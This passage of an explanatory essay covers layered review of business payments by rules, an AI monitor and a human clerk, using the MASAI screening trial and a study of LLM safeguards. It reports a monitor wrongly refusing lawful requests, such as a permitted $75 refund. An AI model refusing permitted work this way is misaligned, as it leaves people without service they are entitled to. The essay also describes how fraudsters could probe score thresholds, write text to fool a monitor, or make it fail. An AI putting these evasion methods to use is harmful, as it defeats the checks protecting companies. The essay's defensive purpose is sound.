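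The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It used this measure because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do. The difference is too small to show that the AI reduced interval cancers.

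In payment-review terms, the trial's catch rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. This is the best available evidence that software can redirect people's attention without loss of accuracy. The AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it supports dropping the second reader on low-risk cases but not dropping the only one. The closest equivalent in payments would be a company under dual control that keeps two approvers for the riskiest tenth of its payments and one for the rest. The trial didn't test the equivalent of sending nine payments in ten with no human review.

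The greater difficulty in applying the trial to payments is that fraudsters, unlike tumours, adapt to the software. A fraudster who discovers that a score of 9 gets less scrutiny will try to make his payments score 9. He can send small test invoices to find the threshold, or write text intended to lower the score. The 44% saving depends on low scores being reliably safe, and in payments they become less reliable as soon as someone has a reason to seek them.

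The radiologists may also have benefited from software that was usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These studies were smaller or less rigorous than MASAI. But in payments an attacker can cause such AI errors on purpose, and an invoice that deceives the monitor will also reach the clerk with the monitor's favourable opinion.

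One remedy is to have the person and the model judge each case separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. Scans above a set risk score went to the radiologists' joint meeting even if neither had flagged them, and this worked better than the conventional procedure. A payment screen could likewise show the clerk the invoice and account history first, and the monitor's recommendation only after she has recorded her own view.

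### One day of 10,000 payments

Every figure in this example is assumed, and a company would need its own:

- Ten of the 10,000 payments are bad. Each loses $5,000 if it goes out, and none of the money comes back.
- A person who reads every payment spends 30 seconds on each and stops four of the ten bad ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones.
- The rule engine stops five bad payments and 1% of the harmless ones.
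- The model stops six bad payments and 0.4% of the harmless ones.
- In the combined design, the model reviews whatever passes the rules, and catches two of the remaining five bad payments. Everything that either one stops goes to a person.
- That person spends ten minutes on each referral and stops 90% of the bad payments and 2% of the harmless ones. The rest go out the same day.
- Staff cost $60 an hour and the model costs $50 a day. Each harmless payment that doesn't go out costs $50 in late fees and trouble.

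Two of these figures have some connection to evidence from coding. Auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary commands, and the figure of four in ten for a person reading everything is generous compared with the testers' 14%.

| | Person on all | Rules only | Model only | Rules, then model, then person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payments stopped | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Harmless payments stopped | 50 | 100 | 40 | 3 |
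| Staff hours | 83 | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Loss from bad payments | $30,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $18,500 |
| Cost of stopping harmless payments | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $150 |
| Staff and model | $5,000 | $0 | $50 | $1,520 |
| Total | $37,500 | $30,000 | $22,050 | $20,170 |

The combined design costs the least, but it saves less than $2,000 compared with the model alone. The saving is small because the person releases some of the bad payments she is asked to check. If she recognised only 80% of them instead of 90%, the combined design would cost $23,670, more than the model alone. The two designs would cost the same if she recognised about 85%.

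The comparison changes a great deal if stopping a harmless payment is expensive. If each one costs $500, because suppliers hold back deliveries when they aren't paid, the model alone would cost $40,050 a day and the combination $21,520. In this example, the person's value comes mostly from letting good payments through, so a company that judged her only by the fraud she caught would undervalue her work.

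Shared errors also reduce the savings. The model catches 60% of all bad payments but only two of the five that get past the rules, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4. If the misses were independent, the model would catch three of the five, and the combination would save another $4,500 a day. The company might save part of that amount by giving the model documents that the rules don't use, such as contracts and delivery notes.

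When all reviewers must approve a payment, their order affects the cost of reviewing but not which payments go out. Jing and colleagues found that putting Safeguard before Qwen3.5-27B required 1,815 reviews, while the reverse order required 1,973, with the same final approvals. Rules should go first here because they cost almost nothing to run and persuasive text in an invoice can't change their decisions.

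The system should also limit what the person can release. In auto mode, the monitor should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. To take them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A payment system could similarly refuse to release a payment to a changed account number until the clerk has recorded whom she phoned and on which number. This would make it harder to release a bad payment by reflex, and would add a minute to very few referrals.

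All these totals are averages, so none of the four designs removes the need for caps and a fixed ceiling.

### Test payments

The figures a company starts with will become inaccurate as suppliers change, developers update their models and people get used to a new screen. The company can check whether each reviewer still catches bad payments by regularly sending test payments it knows are bad. The software must hold these payments even if a reviewer approves them.

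Each reviewer needs its own tests. If every test has a forged account number, the rule engine will stop them all, and the model could be broken for months without anyone noticing. A test for the model has to satisfy every rule. One example is a second bill for July's timber under a new invoice number. A test for the clerk has to arrive as an ordinary referral. It is also worth giving her a few bad payments marked as safe by the model, to see whether she disagrees with it.

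A fairly small number of tests can reveal a serious decline. Suppose the monitor normally catches 90% of test payments and the company sends 20 a month. If the company investigates whenever the monitor catches 15 or fewer, it will investigate a healthy monitor in about 4% of months. If the catch rate falls to 70%, the company has about a three in four chance of noticing within a month. Smaller declines take longer to detect. The rule engine needs fewer tests because it gives the same answer each time it sees the same payment, but the company should rerun them whenever someone edits a rule.

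The tests should include harmless payments too. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a list of lawful requests that must still go through after any change. When they changed the answer format for the smaller Qwen model, the number of lawful requests it approved rose from 60 to 71 out of 80, but it refused two that it had previously allowed. One was a $75 refund by an employee with authority to refund up to $100. A company that checked only the total would have missed these new refusals.

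Test payments also give human reviewers feedback that the job otherwise lacks. A clerk who misses one learns the same day, without any money being lost, that she has stopped reading. This feedback may matter more once a model does most of the work, because skills can fade. In a study Sánchez cites, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so other causes are possible.

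Test payments only cover tricks that someone has thought of, so a perfect score shows that a reviewer can catch those tricks. The random audit is the better way to find other tricks, and each bad payment it finds can be used as a test payment the next month.

### When the monitor is unavailable

A monitor that has stopped working can appear effective if the software blocks operations whenever it can't read the monitor's answer. Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model to give its reasons and evidence in a structured format, and none of the 80 forbidden operations went through. But in 58 of those cases, the software blocked the operation only because it couldn't read the model's answer. It also blocked 67 of the 80 lawful operations for the same reason. When the researchers forced the model to follow the required format, every answer was readable and still no forbidden operations went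 through.

Payment software should record "no answer" from the monitor separately from "refused", and alert someone when the share of missing answers rises. Blocking any payment without an answer prevents an attacker from getting one through by making the monitor fail, perhaps with an invoice too long for it to process.

It is less obvious what to do with the payments that pile up. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read the scans that the software couldn't process in the standard way. That works for occasional failures, but if a company sends 10,000 payments over a ten-hour day, an hour without the monitor leaves 1,000 waiting. A clerk would need more than eight hours to read them at 30 seconds each, and she would be working in the conditions in which people catch the fewest bad payments.

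Most of the 1,000 payments can probably wait an hour. The rule engine could keep releasing those that need no judgement, such as the usual rent to the landlord's usual account or an invoice already approved for the exact amount, perhaps with a lower daily cap than normal. A clerk could then handle the few remaining payments due that day. The company could also switch to a backup model, but only if it has been testing that model all along. Otherwise it might discover during the outage that the model rejects a fifth of all legitimate payments.

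If the rule engine is down, no payment should go out, because its caps and allowlist limit the damage from mistakes made elsewhere in the process. If the clerk is ill and a referral goes unanswered, the software should pass it to a named deputy and hold the payment until the clerk or the deputy has decided.
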